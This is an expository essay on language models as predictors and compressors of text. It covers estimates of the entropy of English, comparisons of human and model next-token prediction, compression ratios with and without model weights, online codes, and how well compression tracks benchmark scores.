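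Mahoney looked for a better estimate by having a compression program play Shannon's game. The program's log loss is known, so one can see where it falls between the bounds calculated from its guess numbers. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reports bounds of 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character for Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and an actual loss of 2.06, about 62% of the way up. At the same point in Shannon's range, the entropy of English would be 1.04 bits per character. This is the best argument for the one-bit figure, but it assumes that people's confidence varies as the program's does. The program's position in its range also changed with the amount of text, from 91% of the way up on the first 10,000 characters to 62% on the whole novel.

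### People against language models

In the 1990s, people were clearly better than machines at predicting text. Kontoyiannis, then at Stanford, wrote a paper asking why they were so much more efficient at it. As late as 2020, a widely cited comparison still put people ahead, with a perplexity of 12 per word against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits, so lower is better. But the human figure was extrapolated rather than measured directly. Researchers had asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve relating the ratings of some weak language models to their perplexity, and extended it far beyond those models to the rating of human writing.

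Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, reject that estimate and describe two direct tests. The first had 60 participants, drawn from the staff and advisers of Redwood Research, a research organization, and from a Facebook group. They read random web pages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the right one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

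These scores are far below the 80% in Shannon's experiment because a token is usually a word or a large part of one, which is much harder to guess than a letter. The division into tokens may also have confused people. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because the remaining tokens were less confusing or because many of the excluded ones belonged to rare names, which models predict better than people do.

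The second test estimated people's log loss. People can't give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the 54 participants compared two at a time, the real next token and one that GPT-2 small had proposed. They rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing from 11 levels between 1% and 99%. Such comparisons are enough to calculate the probability a person gives the real token. If a person considers only three tokens possible, and thinks the other two are half and a quarter as likely as the real one, the real one's probability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. With many possible tokens, a weighted sample of comparisons gives an estimate.

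Shlegeris and colleagues concluded from 1,640 comparisons that people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. This result is weaker evidence than the first because the score depends heavily on expressing the right degree of confidence. Some participants found the scoring rule hard to understand, and someone who was 99.9% sure could enter only 99%. The first test doesn't have this problem because each guess is either right or wrong.

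Reading times provide evidence without requiring people to guess or bet. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as people do should help explain how long they spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that better language models once explained reading times better, but that studies since about 2022 have found the opposite. The newer models predict words better than readers do.

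Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A model can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it. By age 12, a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep an exact record of the text in front of them. If a passage is repeated thousands of words later, a model can give nearly every word a probability close to 1, but people can't recall it that well. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise warns that models' greater general knowledge may confound the comparison with people, and adds that a good next-token predictor could still plan badly.

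### What the models' scores imply about English

A model's average log loss on English is an upper bound on the entropy of English. In 2019 the best published result on text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to Shannon's 27 characters, was Transformer-XL's 1.08 bits per character. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.709 bits per character for Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on part of the same file. An arithmetic coder using the model's predictions compressed the text to 0.7101 bits per character, not counting the size of the model.

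Part of that improvement may be memorization, because LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a book that Project Gutenberg had released in May 2023, after the model's training, and got about 0.85 bits per character. But Project Gutenberg mostly republishes old books, so the text may already have been online elsewhere when the model was trained. On the other hand, the model was trained on text with capitals and punctuation, so the 27-character version probably put it at a disadvantage.

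Later figures mostly come from ordinary text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, both on excerpts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 natural-log units, or 3.69 bits, per token for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on 925 stories posted on Reddit. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

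| Predictor | Text | Characters allowed | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person (Shannon) | Biography | 27 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Twelve people, bets pooled (Cover and King) | Biography | 27 | 1.25 |
| Best online sessions (Ren and colleagues) | Newspaper | 27 | 1.22 |
| Transformer-XL, 2019 | Wikipedia (text8) | 27 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | Wikipedia (text8) | 27 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | Book | 27 | 0.85 |
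| Llama 3.1 405B | The Pile | All | 0.54 per byte |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reddit stories | All | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The last row shows a worse result, but on a different kind of text. Stories can go in more directions than encyclopedia articles, and Zhong and colleagues find that entropy is lower in children's stories than in poetry. The choice of text can therefore affect the result more than years of progress in models. The alphabet also affects it. Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation add about 0.25 bits per character for most of the best compressors, so 1 bit on Shannon's alphabet corresponds to roughly 1.25 on ordinary prose.

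Models also see far more context than Shannon's subject did. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how much this helps. They took four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, including one they had trained themselves, and calculated the average log loss on the next piece of text after contexts of different lengths. On web pages, the loss after 100 characters was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tried, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models gave almost the same results beyond 1,000 characters, despite different training data.

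Much of the gain from long contexts came from the model predicting more tokens almost with certainty. The rest came from a gradual fall in uncertainty about the other tokens. Scheibner and colleagues tracked their own model during training and found that it learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text much more slowly.

The long-range structure is in the text itself. The researchers counted pairs of characters in the web pages, without using any model, and found that a character carries a very small amount of information about others thousands of characters away. Poetry was different, with a higher loss that did seem to level off. The researchers don't know whether such differences between genres come from the texts or from what the models had seen in training.

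These results make it doubtful that English has a single entropy that longer experiments will find. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg suggested, from Shannon's data, that the uncertainty about the next character falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters before it. The total information in a text would then grow only as √N, so a text four times as long would contain twice as much, and the average per character would approach zero. Scheibner and colleagues find a much slower decline than Hilberg's formula predicts, but can't rule out a limit of zero. Either way, Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 applies to a reader with 100 letters of context, and is not a lower limit for models that read thousands.

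### What became of the one-bit mark?

In 2009 Mahoney wrote that no compression program had yet reached 1 bit per character. On text8, models first did so between 2019, when the best was still at 1.08, and 2023, when LLaMA-7B reached 0.71. Phda9 reached 0.93 on enwik9 in July 2019, but that doesn't count as an earlier success, because much of the formatting in that file is easier to predict than prose.

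Models passed people on some measures of prediction before they passed them at using language. GPT-2 small predicted tokens better than the participants in the 2022 study, but Shlegeris and colleagues note that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. The researchers also describe the language models of 2022 as generally considered below human level at answering questions and writing code, even though GPT-3 was nearly twice as accurate as people at guessing the next token.

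In November 2023, Mahoney wrote on a mailing list that he had started the benchmark with the claim that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test, and that the work was now succeeding. As evidence, he pointed out that the top compressors used neural networks like those in the new language models, but he didn't mention the one-bit mark.

By 2022 models were better than people at predicting ordinary web text. People's scores probably understate what they know, but this can't explain the whole gap. If Shannon's subject had judged her confidence perfectly, her log loss could have been anywhere between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Both of LLaMA-7B's results fall inside that range, so Shannon's experiment alone can't show that the model predicts better than she did. But guessing accuracy and reading times, which don't depend on stating probabilities, both favour the models.

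The human prediction score failed as a test of human-level ability because total log loss can hide weak reasoning when few words depend on reasoning. A model that reasons worse than a person can still get a lower total loss if it knows more names and set phrases, because it predicts the other words better.

Writing also requires less than prediction in one respect, because a writer needs only one good continuation. Predicting well requires giving suitable probabilities to all the continuations people might have chosen, including details of style that don't affect the meaning. Shlegeris and colleagues use this to explain how a model can predict text better than people do and still write worse.

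None of this refutes Mahoney's original argument, which concerned a model that matches the true probabilities of human conversation. Beating people's average score on web pages or encyclopedia articles is a much weaker achievement. His 2009 forecast was also fairly modest. He expected that a program that compressed the benchmark as well as people could predict it would solve the problem of building a language model, but he treated making such a model useful for a particular purpose as a separate problem. He added that nobody had measured how well people could predict that text.

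## Are large language models good compressors once their size is counted?

A file compressed with a language model can't be decompressed without the model. LLaMA-7B can encode Wikipedia text at 0.71 bits per character, but its weights take up about 14 GB, and text8, the file it was tested on, is only 100 MB. If the weights count, large language models are very poor compressors of files that size. They are worthwhile only for much more text, from a few gigabytes for the smallest models to terabytes for the largest, unless the decoder can rebuild the weights without being sent them.

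### Text, images and speech

Delétang and colleagues reported results both with and without counting the size of the weights. They used a gigabyte each of three kinds of data: enwik9, small greyscale patches of photographs from ImageNet, and audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They tested three versions of Chinchilla, with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights, which Google DeepMind had trained on web pages, books and computer code. They also trained some tiny transformers on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9. Transformers can take in only a limited amount of data at once, so the researchers cut everything into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately.

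The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the model's weights. LZMA2 is the compression method used by 7-Zip, PNG is an image format, and FLAC is an audio format.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| gzip, chunks | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG, chunks | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
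| FLAC, chunks | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for the largest model than its table does, 43.4% instead of 48.0% on images and 16.4% instead of 21.0% on speech. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, uses the table's figures. Both of the abstract's figures are lower by exactly 4.6 percentage points, so they probably come from an earlier calculation that left out some fixed overhead per byte. The abstract also compares Chinchilla's result on short chunks with PNG's 58.5% on the whole file. PNG gets 61.7% on chunks of the same size.

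Ordinary compressors do worse on short chunks of text because they save space by referring back to earlier repeats. But Chinchilla's 8.3% is far better even than LZMA2's result on the whole file. It also beats the 10.5% that tufazip reached on enwik9, although tufazip's figure includes the whole program and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Greene avoided the problem of memorized text by testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models' release. The smallest model, with 600 million weights, needed 0.80 bits per byte and a version with 14 billion weights needed 0.60, compared with 2.47 for the conventional program zstd. Large language models therefore predict new text well enough to compress it to a tenth of its size or less, before we count their weights.

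### How can a text model compress a photograph?

Chinchilla accepts only text, so Delétang and colleagues turned each pixel into a character. They halved the pixel's brightness, a number from 0 to 255, and stored the remainder, a single bit, separately and uncompressed. They then gave the model the character that has the halved number in ASCII, the standard numbering of 128 letters, digits and other symbols. The uncompressed bits take up 12.5% of the original size, and the largest model encoded the other seven bits of each pixel in about 2.8 bits on average.

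They cut each speech sample from 16 bits to 8, then prepared the speech in the same way. The cut probably made the speech easier to compress, since quiet passages would become runs of nearly equal values. The model needed only about 0.7 bits to encode the top seven bits of each sample.

A model can compress such data without any knowledge of pictures or sound. In a patch of sky, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so the characters that encode them come from a narrow range. If the next character is always one of eight equally likely ones, a predictor that assigns each a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits per character instead of 7. A language model can infer the range from the preceding characters through in-context learning, because continuing a pattern is also useful in text. Delétang and colleagues found that the compression rate improved within each chunk as the model processed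 more of it, although the model's weights never changed.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* takes the result as evidence that training on varied text leads towards a general-purpose predictor, as Solomonoff's theory would suggest. This interpretation is reasonable, but the patterns involved may be quite simple. PNG does little more than guess each pixel from its neighbours and compress the errors with gzip's method, and the smallest Chinchilla did slightly worse than PNG on images. The researchers acknowledge that some websites may have contained images or sound written out as text, though they consider it unlikely.

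Not every model trained on text has this ability. The tiny transformers all made the image and speech files larger, because they gave most of their probability to characters that are common in Wikipedia. The largest of them did worst, expanding speech to 228% of its original size, compared with 147% for the version with 200,000 weights. According to its documentation, *ts_zip*, whose model has 169 million weights, won't compress binary files much.

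How the bytes are presented also matters. In *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling*, Tsai (2026) had small language models compress PDF files. The models did hardly better than gzip when Tsai turned the bytes into ordinary text, but much better when each byte became a number from 0 to 255 with its own token.

### Languages other than English

Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, on 100 MB samples from eight languages. Without counting the weights, the model compressed English to 25.0% of its original size on average and the other languages to 35.1%. Conventional programs did better. The best one for English averaged 20.3%, and the best one for the other languages averaged 19.0%. The gap was widest for Hindi, where LZMA reached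 8.8% and the model 32.2%.

These figures understate what the model can do. To save computing time, Haddadi and Teahan recorded each token's rank in the model's list of predictions, with 0 for the most likely, and compressed the ranks with the conventional program bzip2 instead of using arithmetic coding. As in Shannon's guessing game, the ranks don't record how probable each prediction was.

Tsai used arithmetic coding with the same model and compressed enwik9 to 8.7% of its original size, compared with 28.0% for enwik8 in Haddadi and Teahan's test. Both used weights rounded to 4 bits, and Tsai found that the rounding barely affected compression, so most of the difference probably comes from the coding method. Even with 3-bit weights, the model compressed English, French, Spanish and Thai to less than 12%. Training data still mattered. Llama did worse on Arabic and Traditional Chinese, and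 a family of smaller models trained mainly on English did much worse on most languages with non-Latin scripts.

Haddadi and Teahan also replaced every letter in enwik8 with another letter, using the same substitutions throughout. The conventional programs compressed the result as well as before, since the frequencies and repeats were the same. The language model's output grew from 28.0% to 63.4% of the original size. The key to such a cipher takes only about 88 bits, since there are 26! ways to rearrange 26 letters. An ideal predictor that knew English would work out the key early on and then compress the rest almost as well as ordinary English. A model of this size evidently didn't, which suggests that its in-context learning is much narrower than Solomonoff induction.

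### Adding the weights

At two bytes per weight, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 GB. If we include the model, the compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia is 14,008% of the original size. The table below gives the combined size of the model and the compressed data, as in a two-part code, for several models on enwik9. SmolLM is a family of small models from the company Hugging Face.

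| Model | Weights (MB) | Compressed file (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 200,000 weights | 0.4 | 309 | 309 |
| Transformer, 800,000 | 1.6 | 217 | 219 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 6.4 | 170 | 177 |
| SmolLM, 135 million | 270 | 114 | 384 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 2,000 | 113 | 2,113 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 14,000 | 102 | 14,102 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 140,000 | 83 | 140,083 |

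As the model grows, the total falls at first, because a few more megabytes of weights shrink the compressed file by far more than that. It then rises, because the best of the tiny transformers already compresses the text to 170 MB, and even a perfect predictor couldn't save more than that. Delétang and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve with their small transformers on shorter pieces of Wikipedia. The best number of weights was larger for longer files.

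To find how long a file must be to justify a larger model, we divide the extra weights by the saving per byte, as in Branwen's calculation for the Hutter Prize. The 70-billion-weight Chinchilla has 138 GB more weights than the 1-billion one and saves 0.030 bytes on each byte of text:

138 GB / (0.113 − 0.083) = 4,600 GB

It is the better choice only for files larger than about 4.6 TB, and it beats gzip only above about 580 GB. Greene's smallest Qwen3 model would need a much smaller file because its weights take only 600 MB at one byte each. It would overtake zstd at 2.88 GB of news if both kept compressing at the rates measured on a 1 MB sample.

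Rounding the weights more coarsely makes the model smaller but its predictions worse. Tsai tried this with SmolLM:

| Bits per weight | Weights (MB) | Compressed file (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 270 | 114 | 384 |
| 8 | 135 | 114 | 249 |
| 4 | 68 | 117 | 185 |
| 3 | 51 | 129 | 180 |
| 2 | 34 | 257 | 291 |

With SmolLM's weights rounded to 3 bits each, the total is 18.0% of the original size, well below gzip's 33.6%. Tsai describes this as a record for language models used without further training, but other compressors do better on the same file. The Hutter Prize winner fx2-cmix reaches about 11%, and Delétang and colleagues' transformer with 3.2 million weights does slightly better than SmolLM. Rounding can remove more than three quarters of SmolLM's bits with little effect on its predictions, which shows that the size of a weights file is a poor measure of how much information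 it contains.

### Small models that win

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues looked for models near the bottom of the U. They trained transformers with up to 20 million weights on 165 GB of text, images, sound or mixtures of these, using raw bytes rather than tokens. They tested each model on a gigabyte of data from a different source than its training data. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia, books, patents and scientific papers had to compress Reddit posts. The percentages below count the weights as part of the compressed size.

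| Data | gzip | Best other conventional program | nncp | Small pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 39.4 | 28.6 (LZMA2) | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| Portrait photographs | 69.8 | 26.0 (JPEG-XL) | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Speech | 81.3 | 53.8 (FLAC) | 50.9 | 48.7 |

The small transformers beat gzip and LZMA2 on all three kinds of data, and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract says they also outperformed the image format JPEG-XL, but its detailed results show JPEG-XL ahead. PNG compressed the same photographs to 42.6% of their original size, so PNG is a weak standard for judging Chinchilla's result on images. The speech figures are higher than those of Delétang and colleagues because this test kept all 16 bits of each sample.

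Bellard's nncp starts untrained and learns from the file itself, yet it compressed text and images slightly better than the pretrained models. A model with only 40 MB of weights can't retain much from 165 GB of training data, and what it retains helps only if it shrinks the compressed data by more than the space it takes up in the weights.

The small models did well only on kinds of data they had been trained on. For example, no model trained without images could beat the standard compressors on images. Adding other kinds of data to the training didn't improve compression of the original kind. A model trained on 33 GB of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text plus 82.5 GB of images or sound. A single model trained on all three kinds was nearly as good as three separate models, but it seems to have learned each kind separately.

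Chinchilla compressed images and speech well without training on either, so *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* concludes that this ability must appear somewhere between 20 million and a billion weights. But Chinchilla was also trained on more text, and more varied text, so the number of weights may not be the only reason. Nobody has yet shown a model that beats other compressors on a gigabyte of data when its own size is counted and also compresses unfamiliar kinds of data well.

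### Never sending the weights

In an online code, the decoder repeats the training, so the file doesn't need to include the weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this to resolve an apparent conflict between neural networks and the minimum description length principle, which says that a good model shortens the total description of the data. Networks with millions of weights seemed too large to do this, yet they worked well on new examples.

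They considered networks that sort photographs into ten categories. The sender and receiver both have the pictures, so the sender transmits only the labels. CIFAR-10, one such collection, has 50,000 training pictures. With no model, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, or 166,000 bits in all. A standard network's weights alone would take 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as much. Even the best methods for shrinking networks left them at 14 million bits.

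Blier and Ollivier then used an online code, sending the labels in blocks and retraining the network after each block. The labels took 45,300 bits in total, 27% of their length without a model, and the final network classified 93.3% of new pictures correctly. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figure was 2% of the length without a model.

The method also distinguishes learning from memorizing. A network can learn random labels perfectly if it sees them often enough. But in an online code, the network has to predict each label before training on it. If the labels are random, earlier ones don't help it predict later ones, and the code is no shorter than it would be without a model.

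The same reasoning applies to language models. The length of the online code is the sum of the losses during training, so developers record nearly everything needed to calculate it. In a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", Jack Rae, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimated this length for the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, which Meta had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 TB of text. The total log loss came to roughly 400 GB, so an online code would have made the text about 14 times smaller. This corresponds to 2.3 bits per token, or 0.57 per byte. Meta used Wikipedia and some books about twice, which makes the ratio slightly better than it would be on text seen only once.

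For data on this scale, even a two-part code works well. LLaMA's weights take up 130 GB at two bytes each, which raises the total from 400 GB to 530 GB, still less than a tenth of the original text. Language models are therefore too big to be good compressors of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, but not of the text they were trained on.

An online code doesn't help much with compressing a new file, however, because the decoder would need either the weights or all of the training text, from which it could rebuild them. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues count the weights for this reason. Rae estimates how well LLaMA compresses its training data, which is what matters for Solomonoff's argument that short descriptions of past data predict new data well.

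### What the online code leaves out

The decoder has to know how to train the network, so both sides must share its architecture, the training method and the way of choosing the initial weights in advance (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, 2026). For a large model, these instructions add little to the file. The training program might take a megabyte, compared with 400 GB for the text. If the model's developers picked the best of a million possible designs, identifying their choice would take another 20 bits.

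But the choice of design matters more than the length of its description suggests. Researchers settled on transformers after years of trying alternatives on similar data, so the design already suits human text. In Solomonoff's terms, they chose a universal machine on which such text has a short description. By the invariance theorem, this choice makes little difference for terabytes of data, but it could easily determine which compressor does best on a megabyte.

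Counting size leaves out the computing. Meta trained the largest LLaMA for about three weeks on 2,048 GPUs. Without the weights, someone decompressing the text would have to repeat this training with exactly the same rounding. Sending the weights avoids the retraining, but compression is still slow. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' best text model took more than five days to compress a gigabyte, while gzip took under two minutes. In *Waiting to Decompress*, Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on compression with language models leave out running times, which largely determine whether anyone would use the method.

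Like Kolmogorov complexity, the online code ignores running time, so a short code doesn't show that the method is computationally efficient. Two models with the same total log loss count as equally good compressors even if one needed a thousand times as much computation.

### How much information do the weights contain?

The losses during training also give an estimate of how much a model has learned. An online code describes both the data and the trained model, because the decoder ends up with both. If we subtract the cost of encoding the same data with the finished model, the remainder should be roughly the information in the model:

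information in the model ≈ total log loss during training − total log loss of the same data under the final model

A model's complexity can be measured by the area between its training loss curve and the curve's final level. Suppose that a model averages 2.3 bits per token while it trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, and that the finished model needs 2.2. The difference of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 140 billion bits, or 17.5 GB. If the model has 65 billion weights stored at two bytes each, they take up 130 GB, and 17.5 GB is only about 13% of that. By this measure, a model can be far simpler than one would expect from its number of weights.

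*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate to compare how much models learn from different data, but describes it as useful rather than rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) proved a related result, that the excess log loss of an online code sets an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. This limit applies to a code that gives short descriptions to the weights the training method tends to produce. The description could be far longer in a different code, such as one that lists every weight in full.

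### From compressed size to a guarantee

The size of a compressed model can also be used to prove how well it will do on new data. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that a model with a short one fits its training data by luck. Suppose that we choose a code for models before seeing the data, and that the training examples are independent. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

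error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where L is the length of the model's description in bits, n is the number of examples, and the errors are rates between 0 and 1.

For a model with 100 million weights trained on 100 million examples, L is 1.6 billion at 16 bits per weight, and the last term is about 2.4. The bound is then uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 1. If the model can be compressed to 10 million bits with the same training error, the term falls to 0.19. The error rate on new examples is then very unlikely to be more than 19 percentage points higher than on the training data.

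Applying this to language models was harder because the log loss of a single token has no upper limit, so one very bad prediction could outweigh everything else. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues solved this by mixing each prediction with a small equal probability for every token. They also restricted training so that a few numbers determined all the changes to the weights, which made the model easy to compress. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, they obtained the first guarantee of this kind that the model would do better than guessing tokens at random.

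That guarantee was weak because it counted whole documents as examples, since the tokens within a document aren't independent. The restricted models also wrote poor text. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count individual tokens, which makes n much larger and gave meaningful guarantees for models as large as Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, after ordinary rounding of the weights. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues found that the guarantees should improve with scale if the training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, partly because rounding does less damage to larger models.

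The guarantees are still much looser than the results developers get by testing a model on new text. They are useful because they hold without such a test and help explain why models with billions of weights don't just memorize their training data. They apply only to text from the same source as the training data, and only to the loss on the next token. They don't show whether a model with a lower loss will also be better at answering questions or writing programs.

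## Do models that compress better also perform better?

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 31 publicly available language models. It compared the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent text with the model's average score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models that compressed the text better scored higher, and the results lay close to a straight line.

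### A straight line across 31 models

All 31 were base models. Nineteen were general-purpose models from nine families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The other twelve specialized in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own field. Huang and colleagues used the newest text they could get, so that it was unlikely to be in the models' training data, and chose text that suited each ability. They gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context improves compression but doesn't help with short questions.

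| Ability | Text compressed | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, September to October 2023 | 131 million | NQ, TriviaQA, ARC-C, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | Code from GitHub, mainly Python, June to September 2023 | 98 million | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers, September to October 2023 | 101 million | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math |

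The overall correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a falling line and 0 that there is no linear relationship. The typical error was 3.1 percentage points. The correlation was about −0.95 for each of the three abilities. Even single benchmarks fitted well, with −0.951 for TriviaQA's trivia questions and −0.890 for MMLU's exam questions. The fit is surprisingly good, given that rewording a prompt can change a score by two points.

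Compression predicted performance well only when the compressed text suited the task. Compression of GitHub code predicted general knowledge much less well, as did compression of web pages for mathematics. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone.

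Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation. These models gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in two of the benchmarks, which suggests that their training data included some of the questions. Most of their scores were above the line. Leaving them out was reasonable, but their scores also show that a developer can raise a benchmark score without improving compression in general. Huang and colleagues add that their result may not hold for long contexts, for fine-tuned models, or for models too weak to have acquired the abilities tested.

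The best replication with newer models covers only code. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, plotted models such as Qwen2.5-Coder in the same way and at first found no clear relationship. One reason was that some models could solve a problem but gave the answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. On one benchmark, the program extracted nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. A little extra training on correctly formatted examples reduced that number to one.

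After training all the models in this way, Xuyang and colleagues tested them on writing, repairing and explaining code in several programming languages. They measured compression on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. Under such a relationship, each equal drop in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If a drop of 0.1 bits takes a model from 20% to 30%, the next takes it to 45%. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since two more such drops would take the score above 100%. The fit was weaker for individual tasks than for the average, especially for code repair.

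### What else could produce the line?

A company that can afford a larger network can usually also afford more and better training text. Both improve compression and benchmark scores. The linear relationship between compression and scores could therefore appear even if some ways of improving compression did not improve ability. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.935 between model size and one measure of compression based on models' internal representations. An adjusted measure had a correlation of 0.430 with size but 0.917 with capability, so size may not explain the whole relationship.

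Nineteen general-purpose models also give less evidence than nineteen independent experiments would, because models in the same family share much of their design and training data, and companies copy each other's methods.

Average benchmark scores are also a narrow measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition covers success in a wide range of environments, while these benchmarks consist mostly of short problems with known answers. A model may also fail because it misidentifies the task in the prompt, so a larger model may score higher partly because it is better at identifying the task. The blogger nost (2021) points out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on most of one set of language tasks as BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities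 that the prompts didn't bring out, or its extra size had added surprisingly little.

A stricter test varies how well models compress while keeping their size and training data nearly the same. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) used models from another researcher, who had trained the same 24-layer network on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. They measured each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the correct answers, and compared this with its scores on those benchmarks.

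| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation between bits per byte and score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.30 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 10% of the variation in scores, compared with about 86% for Huang and colleagues' overall figure. The gap is partly because these models were all about equally capable. Their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs of the same training, so there was little real difference between models for compression to predict. But noise can't fully explain the weak correlations, because BLiMP had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation.

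Schaeffer and Koyejo's explanation is that a multiple-choice score depends on only some of the bits needed to encode the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the four listed answers a combined probability of 1/64, and the right answer gets half of that. Encoding the right answer takes 7 bits, 6 to specify that it is one of the four and 1 to specify which. A second model gives the four answers a combined probability of 1/4, and the right answer again gets half. This model needs only 3 bits, but it is no better at choosing among the four. In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the bits that specify that the answer is one of the four, which have no effect on accuracy.

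Measuring compression in bits per byte doesn't remove the tokenizer's influence. Suppose a tokenizer has 65,536 tokens, which average four bytes each in English. An untrained model that considers them all equally likely needs 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte, which is half the length of the raw text. This reduction comes entirely from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary is made up of common strings. On English web text, the vocabulary that gave an untrained model the best compression had about 24,000 tokens. Bits per byte is still a sound measure of compression, since the tokenizer is part of the compressor, but the tokenizer's contribution makes it a less reliable measure of what the network has learned.

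### How well does loss predict a single task?

Developers want to use the loss of small models to predict what large ones will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of this method. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to predict.

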